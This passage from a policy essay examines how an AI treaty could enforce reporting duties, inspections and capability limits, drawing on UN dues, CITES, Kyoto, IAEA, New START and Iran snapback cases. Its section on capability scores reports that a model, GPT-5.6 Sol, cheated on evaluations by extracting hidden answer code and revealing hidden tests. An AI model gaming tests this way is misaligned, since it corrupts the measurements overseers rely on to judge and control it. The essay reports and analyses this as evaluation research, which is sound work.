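The deadline must also be a calendar date. Scher and colleagues tie the deadline for reporting a large training run to the start of that run, so if no report arrives, the inspectorate can't tell whether a state broke the rule or had no run planned. A treaty could instead require every state to list its planned runs each quarter or declare that it has none, so that a missing report would always be a violation.

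### Unpaid dues at the United Nations

The UN Charter has a trigger of this kind for unpaid dues. Under Article 19, a member whose arrears equal or exceed its contributions for the previous two full years "shall have no vote in the General Assembly". The UN sends the bills and keeps the accounts, so it can calculate the arrears itself. A UN spokesman quoted by China Daily (2026) said the loss of a vote was "not a decision of the Secretary-General".

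The Assembly can let a debtor vote if it couldn't pay for reasons beyond its control. In 2021, Iran and the Central African Republic lost their votes, while Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia kept theirs under an Assembly resolution, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran, Central African Republic Lose Voting Rights in UN General Assembly*. Nine members lost their votes in early 2026, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026). Venezuela, one of the nine, owed $38 million.

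The rule failed when the debtors were great powers. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping operations, chiefly in the Congo, that they considered unlawful. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were ordinary UN expenses. By late 1964 the Soviet Union owed more than two years' contributions, and in January 1965 France did too. The United States argued that both had lost their votes automatically. The Soviet Union replied that only a two-thirds vote of the Assembly could suspend a member's rights.

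Delegates avoided voting because they feared that the Soviet Union would leave the UN. According to UN General Assembly records, the Secretary-General announced an understanding on 1 December 1964 that the Assembly would deal only with matters it could settle without objection. The Assembly worked this way for almost the whole session. In August 1965 the United States stopped pressing the issue, but reserved the right to refuse payments itself.

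Nobody disputed the amount, but the debtors denied that they had to pay it. An AI treaty would therefore have to make the duty to file a declaration as clear as the deadline. The penalty was also weak because it took effect only if somebody held a vote and turned the Soviet delegate away, so the members avoided it by doing nothing.

The United States, which owes 22% of the regular budget, may be the next test. It paid nothing toward that budget in 2025 and owed nearly $2.2 billion on it by January 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Peacekeeping debt also counts toward the loss of a vote. casquebleu, in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, calculated that the total American debt in September 2025 was more than one year's contributions but not quite two, so the United States kept its vote for 2026. Whether it keeps its vote in 2027 depends on how much it has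 paid by that January.

Part of this debt is also disputed. Congress capped the US share of peacekeeping costs at 25% in the 1990s, but the UN charges 26.15%. The cap alone had caused more than $1 billion in arrears before 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026).

### Wildlife reports and emissions inventories

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, has a penalty for missing reports. Each member must report its trade in listed species by 31 October of the following year. If a member misses three years in a row without adequate justification, a committee of governments gives it 60 days to file. If it still hasn't filed, the secretariat recommends that all other members stop trading listed species with it.

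CITES's *Submission of annual reports* (2025) describes how this worked for eleven states that the committee named in November 2023. Eight filed within the 60 days. On 12 January 2024 the secretariat announced trade suspensions against the other three: Brunei, Somalia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Saint Vincent's reports arrived the same day, and the secretariat lifted that suspension at once. Brunei filed in February. Ten of the eleven had filed within four months of the warning, although some had not reported for years before it.

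Somalia was still under suspension a year later, as was Afghanistan, which had been suspended since 2013. The threat of suspension works on governments that want the trade and are able to write a report. It also has to be repeated, since by early 2025 the secretariat had a list of seven more states with three years of reports missing.

The committee has to judge whether a state's justification is adequate, so the finding isn't fully automatic. But a suspension for missing reports ends as soon as they arrive, and the committee didn't need to vote on Saint Vincent. CITES also suspends trade with states whose wildlife laws are inadequate, and those cases are harder to close. In February 2025 Oman asked the committee to lift such a suspension because it had passed a law, though not yet the regulations to implement it. Kuwait and other Asian members supported Oman. The European Union and Britain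 were among those who objected, partly because lifting the suspension would be unfair to other states in the same position, according to the CITES record of the meeting. Kuwait called for a vote.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let countries trade emissions allowances only if they kept reliable accounts of their emissions. Greece had outsourced its accounts to the National Observatory of Athens. The contract expired in early 2007 and the ministry did nothing to replace it, according to Energia.gr's *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year*. On 17 April 2008 the treaty's enforcement branch, a panel of legal experts, declared Greece in non-compliance and barred it from trading. The panel restored Greece's right to trade on 13 November, after Greece sent new reports and plans and reviewers visited the country, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law.

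The panel later also suspended Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania, and all five regained their rights. These cases were harder than a missed deadline because experts had to decide whether a country's accounts were good enough. But the penalty was fixed in advance, and no government could veto it. Kyoto's rules also set numerical thresholds for some defects. A state could lose its trading rights if its inventory was more than six weeks late or omitted a source that produced at least 7% of the state's emissions. Reviewers could establish lateness from the calendar, but they had to estimate the missing emissions to apply the 7% threshold.

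None of these states was a great power, and the United States never joined the protocol. States can also escape automatic penalties by withdrawing. Canada had faced proceedings over its own accounts in 2008, and in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target, it announced that it was leaving the protocol.

### Reports without a penalty

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks by 15 April each year, but they face no penalty if they don't. In 2024, 113 states filed, a record but only about 60% of the membership. By 12 September 2025, nearly five months after the deadline, 108 of the 189 members had filed, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

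The members disagree about whether they have to file the reports. Some consider filing entirely voluntary, others see it as a political obligation, and several have proposed making it mandatory, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

The penalty may explain only part of the difference from CITES, because the biological reports also ask for more sensitive information, including about defence research. The number of reports has also risen for about a decade without any threat of punishment. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) adds that the reports aren't detailed enough to show whether a state is complying with the convention.

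The Chemical Weapons Convention makes declarations mandatory, but a late one brings no automatic penalty. New members must make their first declaration within 30 days. The United States joined in April 1997 but didn't declare its chemical industry until 2000, because Congress was slow to pass the necessary law. The other members could see that the declaration was missing but did little more than complain.

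Syria, by contrast, filed its declaration in 2013, but inspectors soon found gaps that repeated amendments didn't close. The members suspended its voting rights only in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15, after investigators had also concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons.

### South Korea, Egypt and Iran

If governments decide which false or incomplete declarations to punish, they can be more lenient with their friends. The standard example comes from the IAEA, whose members must declare their nuclear material and much of the work they do with it.

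In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%, and separated a little plutonium in 1982, without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chairman of the agency's board expressed serious concern, but the board made no formal finding of non-compliance. In early 2005 the agency reported that Egypt had failed to declare some uranium and a series of small experiments, and the board again made no such finding.

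In September 2005 the same board found Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and reported the case to the UN Security Council the following February. South Korea is an American ally, Egypt was a major recipient of American aid, and Iran was an American adversary.

There are good arguments that the cases differed. Iran had concealed parts of its programme for 18 years, bought centrifuge technology on the black market, repeatedly changed its story and was building a large enrichment plant. South Korea's experiments were tiny, the agency found no sign that they had continued, and the government itself reported the enrichment.

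But these differences don't explain everything. The agency had described most of Iran's failures by November 2003, and the board deplored them then without calling them non-compliance. The board made that finding almost two years later, after Iran restarted work it had suspended during talks with European governments. Libya also confessed, in 2003, and the board still found it in non-compliance. The board praised Libya's cooperation, however, and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's inspections until 2005, argued that the board should have made formal findings on South Korea and Egypt too.

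His position seems right, because a finding that a declaration was false doesn't have to carry the same penalty in every case. The board could have recorded all four violations and then explained why Iran's deserved a stronger response. Its decision to withhold the finding made a defensible distinction look like favouritism.

A numerical threshold would not have reproduced the board's distinction between Iran and South Korea. In 1991 Iran imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium without declaring it, far more than South Korea's 0.2 grams. But the IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium is ten tonnes, so a trigger set there would have missed this import too. Iran's case differed mainly in the long concealment and the purpose other governments suspected, and assessing both requires judgment.

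An AI treaty could still apply one size limit to everybody, such as the 100 H100-equivalents suggested earlier for unregistered sites. Any larger undeclared cluster would lead to a formal finding, and the penalty would be either mild or left to the council.

### A model trigger for AI declarations

For missing and late reports, an AI treaty can make both the finding and the penalty automatic. One version, with a filing every quarter, might look like this:

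| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| What each state files | The number, type and serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster; each site's address and owner; all training runs above 10^22 FLOP planned for the next quarter |
| Nothing to report | The state files a form that says so |
| Deadline | 23:59 UTC on the last day of the quarter |
| Proof | The filing system issues a time-stamped receipt, and the inspectorate publishes the list of filers the next day |
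| Notice | On day 1 after the deadline, the system notifies the government and all other members |
| Period to cure | 30 days, with technical help on request |
| First consequence | From day 31, other members stop exporting AI chips to the state |
| End | Exports resume when the system accepts a complete form |

The treaty can deal with common excuses for missed declarations in advance. CITES lets its secretariat extend a deadline if the state asks in writing beforehand and gives a good reason. An AI treaty could avoid judging reasons by giving every state one 30-day extension every two years. If the inspectorate's system failed, the deadline would be extended by the length of the failure.

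A government might withhold a declaration to gain time for a forbidden run, and 1,000 H100s can exceed 10^24 FLOP within the thirty-day cure period. Inspections should therefore continue during that period. Inspectors would approve no new runs in the meantime, because they can approve only what a state has declared. A second late report within two years could shorten the cure period to ten days.

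The drafters also need to prevent a repeat of 1964, when the penalty disappeared because nobody was willing to apply it. One way is to let members ship AI chips only to states with a valid certificate, which each accepted filing would renew until 30 days after the next deadline. Without a new accepted filing, the certificate would expire and the shipments would stop without anyone having to act. A government that wanted to spare an ally would have to break the export rule itself.

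This wouldn't make the trigger equally strong against every country. A halt in chip exports to the United States would depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, and Taiwan relies on American protection. But a missed filing is about the easiest violation to fix, since the government only has to send the form, so a great power would be less likely to let the penalty begin.

### Weak administrations and careful cheats

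One objection is that such a trigger would punish the wrong states. The countries that miss CITES reports are mostly small, poor or at war, and even Greece failed to report because a contract had expired. Bhutan told the members of the Biological Weapons Convention that the main obstacle to reporting was a lack of resources, not of political will. By contrast, a government running a secret training programme would make sure to file its declarations on time.

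The first half of the objection is manageable. Most states have few large chip clusters or none, so their form would take minutes, and the inspectorate could send it already filled in with the previous quarter's data. CITES runs an assistance programme for states with compliance problems, which was helping eight states in early 2025. The CITES cure period also let most of the late filers avoid any penalty. Aid and extra time would help less in a state like Somalia, whose administration barely functions. The treaty could exempt states with no known covered clusters from the halt in exports until they order enough chips to build one.

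The trigger can't catch a well-prepared false report, but filing one commits a cheating government to specific claims. Suppose inspectors find 3,000 chips in a building. Without a declaration, the owner can say that 1,000 of them arrived last week, or that nobody knew the site had to register. If the government has declared 2,000 chips with their serial numbers every quarter for two years, inspectors can check the extra 1,000 against factory and sales records. The government can't then claim that it never counted the chips, though inspectors may still have to decide whether the error was deliberate.

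A duty to declare can also reveal old violations. South Korea disclosed its uranium experiments while preparing its first declaration under a new IAEA agreement that required more information than before. Inspectors had already become curious about the laboratory, so the disclosure wasn't purely voluntary, and South Korea had reason to hope for lenient treatment. Automatic penalties would discourage such corrections, just as they would discourage governments from reporting forbidden runs. It would be safer to let governments correct past declarations without penalty until inspectors give notice of a visit to the site.

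## Refused inspections

An outright refusal to admit inspectors can be almost as easy to detect as a missed declaration, which shows up in the inspectorate's own records. But governments rarely refuse outright. Instead, they say that the request is invalid, that the building is unsafe, or that inspectors may see only part of it.

To make refusal an automatic trigger, a treaty has to settle five things before anyone requests an inspection.

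| Element | What makes it a fact | How a government can dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid request | The inspectorate confirms that the form is complete | The request goes beyond the treaty or relies on a rival's spying |
| Named place | Coordinates and a boundary on a map | Part of the site is a military base |
| Clock | A number of hours from a time-stamped notice | The site is dangerous, or the country is at war |
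| Authorised team | Names on a list that the state has already accepted | One of the inspectors is a spy |
| Recorded outcome | Both sides sign a list of what inspectors asked to see and what they saw | The state limited access but didn't refuse it |

If the signed list shows that nobody opened Hall 3 by the deadline, an official can apply the penalty without asking why. A host could block the penalty by refusing to sign, so the treaty should also accept the inspectors' own time-stamped video as evidence.

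### North Korea, 1993

North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. From July 1992, inspectors' samples contradicted this, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium and waste that North Korea presented didn't match each other and weren't consistent with a single round of processing. The agency suspected that two sites at the Nyongbyon research centre held more waste. In September, officials briefly visited one of them, a one-storey building under military control. They later learned that it had an underground level they hadn't seen.

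On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both sites, beyond the routine ones. North Korea had already objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. On 10 March it cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the "state of semi war" that it had declared the day before. On 16 March it accused agency officials of joining a hostile plot. Blix answered that military sites weren't exempt and that "semi war" didn't suspend the agreement. North Korea had meanwhile announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but withdrawal took three months, and its inspection duties continued during that time.

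On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance for denying access. The board separately found that inspectors couldn't verify whether nuclear material had gone into weapons, but it did not conclude that any had. In November, the Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted Blix telling the UN that his agency still "has not asserted" this. The board could therefore act on the refusal without proving what the sites contained. Its resolution also stated the remedy, which was to let the IAEA in "without further delay".

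In May 1993, the UN Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. Inspectors returned to the country's declared sites in March 1994, but the IAEA reported that year that North Korea had stopped them from carrying out some of the agreed activities at its plutonium plant. In October, a deal with the United States postponed inspection of the two waste sites for years. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

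### The chemical weapons challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention is meant to settle most of North Korea's objections in advance. Any member can request a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere on another member's territory, and the other member has to permit it. Under the convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, the head of the inspectorate checks that the request contains the required information. The inspection then goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to block it, which takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. The council may block a request only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

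The timetable below shows the slowest case the rules allow, according to the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

| Hours after the team enters the country | Latest time for each step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The host learns which site the inspectors want |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The team reaches the site's perimeter |
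| 108 | The team gets inside, even if the two sides still disagree about the perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection ends |

An official could check these deadlines with a clock. But *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, also provides for "managed access". The host can cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some buildings of their choice, but it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it conceals does not violate the treaty. Whether an effort was reasonable is a matter of judgment, so the council considers the inspectors' report and decides whether the state complied.

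No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, although the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating it. A member that requests one has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy. It will also be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and the accused member can respond with a request of its own.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the chemical attack at Douma in April 2018. Instead they bombed three Syrian sites a week later, and the article questions the choice of one of them. Inspectors could have checked that site first, and if Syria had refused to let them in, the refusal would have been a recorded violation.

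An AI treaty could reduce the reluctance to accuse by having the inspectorate choose some sites at random, so that a visit would not imply that anyone suspected the host.

### Russia and New START

New START let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases. Both countries stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume in 2022, Russia objected that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace kept its inspectors from travelling on equal terms. On 8 August, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, citing a clause that allowed temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases". The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming.

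On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections. It did not find that Russia had exceeded the treaty's limit on warheads. Three weeks later President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data and notifications. As a result, both governments knew less about each other's weapons.

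Both sides agreed that no inspections were taking place but disagreed about whether the exemption clause covered the reason, and the treaty gave nobody the power to decide. An AI treaty with an automatic trigger would need a closed list of exceptions, each with an expiry date. If travel restrictions were on the list, the inspectorate could arrange its own flights for inspectors so that a state couldn't use the restrictions as an excuse.

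### Iran since 2021

Iran reduced inspectors' access in stages. In February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped applying an arrangement that allowed wider inspections than its basic agreement with the IAEA. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras. In September 2023 it barred several of the most experienced inspectors, using its legal right to reject individuals. Iran considered the earlier access voluntary, so none of these steps was as clear a refusal as North Korea's.

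On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it hadn't explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment site at Isfahan on the day Israel's bombing began, and that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the site is. Iran failed to provide access on the scheduled date, but no fair treaty would penalise it for cancelling a visit during an air raid.

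Later that month Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, citing safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors haven't entered the bombed sites since. Before the war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and much of it is still unaccounted for.

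*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board in November that no technical reason prevented access to the other sites. Iran's ambassador answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The IAEA has acknowledged that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation" and proposed a gradual return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

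Iran's argument that inspections were unsafe was strong in June 2025. It had weakened by that November, but a second war began in February 2026, and Iran can reasonably fear that an inspection report would help someone choose targets. An AI treaty could pause the inspection deadline for as long as independent engineers certify that a building is dangerous, but it would be unrealistic to expect a government to admit inspectors on behalf of members that are threatening to bomb it again.

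The agency's statute says the board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The board deferred the report on Iran three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance. That finding concerned the old uranium traces, not the refusal to admit inspectors. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* predicted little action because Russia and China had voted against the resolution and can veto sanctions.

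### The snapback of UN sanctions

The 2015 nuclear deal had a way around that veto. The Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran in Resolution 2231, which also set out how they could return, a procedure called snapback:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. A 30-day clock starts.
3. The Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one, the Council's president must.
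4. Unless that resolution passes, the old sanctions return when the 30 days are over.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally protect an ally by vetoing sanctions, but under snapback it could restore sanctions by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted. This consequence was automatic once triggered, but a government first had to decide whether Iran's conduct was significant and whether to send the notification.

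On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council that Iran was violating the 2015 nuclear deal, which started a 30-day countdown to restoring UN sanctions. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

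Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the notification was invalid because the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. In October they and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. Western governments treat the sanctions as binding, but Russia and China had not accepted them by the end of 2025 and sided with Iran again in the September 2026 vote. Sanctions depend on each country's customs officers and banks to enforce them, so two large trading partners can undo much of their effect.

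States can also dispute who may trigger snapback. In August 2020 the United States tried to do so after it had left the deal, but thirteen of the other fourteen Council members said that it no longer had the right, and they ignored the attempt. An AI treaty could avoid both disputes about the notification by starting the countdown when inspectors record a refusal, so that no government has to send one, but it would still depend on its members to apply the penalty.

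### What inspectors need to see at an AI site

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but change the vote. Their Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory and never have to refuse one. The convention excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote, but on a council of two that would leave nobody to vote. The treaty would need a larger council, or an independent official who checks only whether the request is complete.

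Other parts of the draft suit automatic enforcement better. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and inspectors come from lists drawn up in advance. Officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site during those 24 hours. The chemical rules exempt people and their private cars from such searches, which would be a serious gap for AI, since a server with eight H100s fits in the back of an estate car. The draft doesn't set a penalty for refusal, so the council would have to decide on one.

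How much a visit exposes depends on the question inspectors have to answer.

| Question | Narrowest useful check | What it could still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips are here? | Open the cabinets with all screens off and read serial numbers | The site's computing capacity and its suppliers |
| Are the chips off? | Read the power meters and seal the switches | Little beyond the site's power supply |
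| Did a training run stay below the limit? | Examine logs and repeat parts of the run | Code, data and training methods |

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) proposes letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For a chip count, inspectors could use cameras that the state supplies and both sides have tested, then leave them behind. The inspectors would report only whether the count matched the declared number.

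Inspectors can also limit what they see by choosing cabinets at random, as the chemical rules allow. Suppose a building has 200 cabinets and ten of them hold undeclared AI chips. If inspectors pick 40 at random, they have about a 90% chance of opening at least one of the ten. If only one cabinet holds undeclared chips, the chance falls to 20%. One cabinet can hold 72 chips, well above Scher and colleagues' limit, so inspectors enforcing that limit would have to open nearly every cabinet.

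A standard check like this would make refusal harder to justify, because a government couldn't claim that inspectors wanted to read its code. It would also turn partial access into a yes-or-no question of whether the host opened every cabinet the inspectors selected. Secrecy would remain a real objection at a military data centre, where even the number of chips may be secret.

Many sites belong to companies, and an owner might refuse entry even if the government wanted to cooperate. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state take account of constitutional limits on searches. US rules call for written notice to the owner, and if that isn't possible, the Bureau of Industry and Security may post the notice at the site. An AI treaty with a 24-hour deadline would have to hold the state responsible for getting a warrant in time.

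### Refusal as a violation in itself

In sport, refusing a drug test is an offence whether or not the athlete took anything. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who refuses without "compelling justification" normally gets a four-year ban, the same as for deliberately using a steroid. If the ban for refusing were shorter, an athlete who had doped would do better to refuse the test.

The same reasoning applies to states. If the penalty were two years without chip sales for a forbidden training run but only three months for a refused inspection, a government that had carried out such a run would refuse the inspection. But equal penalties would be harsh on a government that was hiding something else, as Saddam Hussein was when he kept inspectors out of his palaces. A penalty that starts small and grows until inspectors get in would work better in both cases. An innocent government could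 end it within days by admitting them, while a guilty one that kept refusing would eventually lose as much as if inspectors had caught it.

Athletes also dispute whether a test was valid. In 2018 the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang challenged the credentials of the testers who came to his home, and a guard smashed the container holding his blood sample. Swimming's governing body accepted his objection, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport eventually banned him for more than four years. In its view, he could have left the sample with the testers and contested their papers afterwards. A treaty could likewise require a state to admit inspectors first, then let it have the evidence thrown out if the request turned out to be invalid. This works less well for inspections than for blood samples, because a rival would still know what its inspectors saw even if a tribunal excluded the evidence.

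The comparison is also weaker because drug testers don't compete against the athletes. A state could request inspections of its rival's military bases to learn their layout, or use up the 20 inspections a year that Scher and colleagues allow in each country to cause disruption. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits inspections to the suspected violation, and its council can consider afterwards whether the request was abusive and whether the accuser should pay. A numerical rule would be easier to apply. For example, each state could get five requests a year and lose one from the next year's allowance whenever inspectors found nothing, but this would also discourage honest requests.

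No chemical challenge inspection has taken place in nearly thirty years, which suggests that governments are more likely to request too few inspections than too many, although the safeguards against abuse may partly explain this. Refusal should therefore count as a narrow violation. If inspectors from the agreed list reached the named site and the host didn't let them complete the standard chip count within 24 hours of the notice, other members would stop exporting AI chips to that state until it did. The council would still need other evidence to find that the state had carried out a forbidden training run. Searches of departing vehicles would have to start as soon as the notice is given, because 24 hours is long enough to empty a small site.

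## Limits on what an AI system can do

A capability limit would prohibit any AI system that can do certain dangerous things, such as break into well-protected computer networks or help people design a new pathogen, regardless of how many chips trained it. This would target the danger directly, whereas a refused inspection is easy to record but doesn't show whether the state has built anything dangerous.

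A limit on what an AI system can do would allow a harmless weather model that a cap of 10^24 FLOP prohibits, and it would still cover a dangerous model that better algorithms had made possible to train below the cap. Scher and colleagues say their draft aims to halt "dangerous AI capabilities advancement", although its numerical limits apply to compute and chips. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model is powerful enough to need extra caution, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. But they have no common benchmark, and each company decides for itself whether a model has reached its threshold.

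Inspectors may catch a violation of a capability limit too late, because they can test a model only once it exists, and by then someone may have copied the weights. With a compute limit, they can stop a training run as it approaches the limit.

### What goes into a capability score

To test a model, evaluators choose a set of tasks and connect the model to a harness, the software that presents the tasks and manages the model's tools and memory. They also decide how much computation the model may use, how hard to work at drawing out its best performance (which researchers call elicitation), and how to score its attempts. Any of these choices can change whether the model tests above or below a limit.

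Scoring greatly affected the result when METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and on another its submissions included code to reveal the hidden tests.

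| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first would place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the American company Anthropic. If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be legal by the first estimate and illegal by the other two. The ban would fail the first of the six tests, because its drafters wouldn't have fully stated what they were forbidding.

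A rule on cheating would settle which row to use, but the top of the first interval would still be eight times the bottom. By comparison, the European Commission's 30% tolerance for compute estimates spans less than a factor of two. Someone would also have to judge which attempts were cheating. A model that breaks into the scoring system hasn't done its assigned task, but it has shown a skill that a treaty on cyberattacks might be meant to limit.

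The choice of harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's next flagship model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

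| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under a 50% limit, Astra would be legal in three of these twelve conditions and illegal in the other nine. Evaluators can't resolve this by testing only at the highest reasoning effort, because Astra's best score came at the third-highest setting. In the Standard harness, it also did better with no reasoning than with low effort.

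Both harnesses have a sensible purpose. ARC Prize uses the first to compare models under the same conditions and the second to see how well a model does with its developer's own tools. But people easily mix them up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses.

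The harness also makes it harder to identify the responsible state, which is the third of the six tests. If a company in one country trained a model that scores 62.7%, and a customer in another wrote the harness that raises its score to 99.9%, each government could blame the other.

### Thresholds that need expert judgment

Companies usually define their thresholds for the most serious dangers by what a model could do in the real world, so a single test score can't establish whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's policy, for example, rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

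OpenAI took 25 days to conclude that Astra met the Critical level of cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that level. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" it. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did.

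Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a private test from 20 more recent flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both and built working attacks. This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but a government facing sanctions could argue that these targets weren't "many" systems, or that the experts had helped too much.

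On 7 August OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls, more than three weeks before it reached a finding. A company can reasonably take precautions on a suspicion, because it loses time and money if it is mistaken. If a treaty halted chip sales to a state whenever nobody could rule out a capability, it would punish the state for the evaluators' uncertainty.

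Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, though it says this is difficult to establish with full confidence. It concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model is below CB-2.

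Two chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. In another exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the teams that included a plant-disease specialist from those that didn't.

One government could conclude from this second result that the model was replacing specialists. Another could point out, as Anthropic does, that the specialists noticed technical details the model missed, and that the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgment. CB-2 therefore fails the first test, although it easily passes the fifth because it is so close to the danger.

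The wording of the CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to concern assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. A company can revise its own policy, but the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate every change.

### Why a low score doesn't prove compliance

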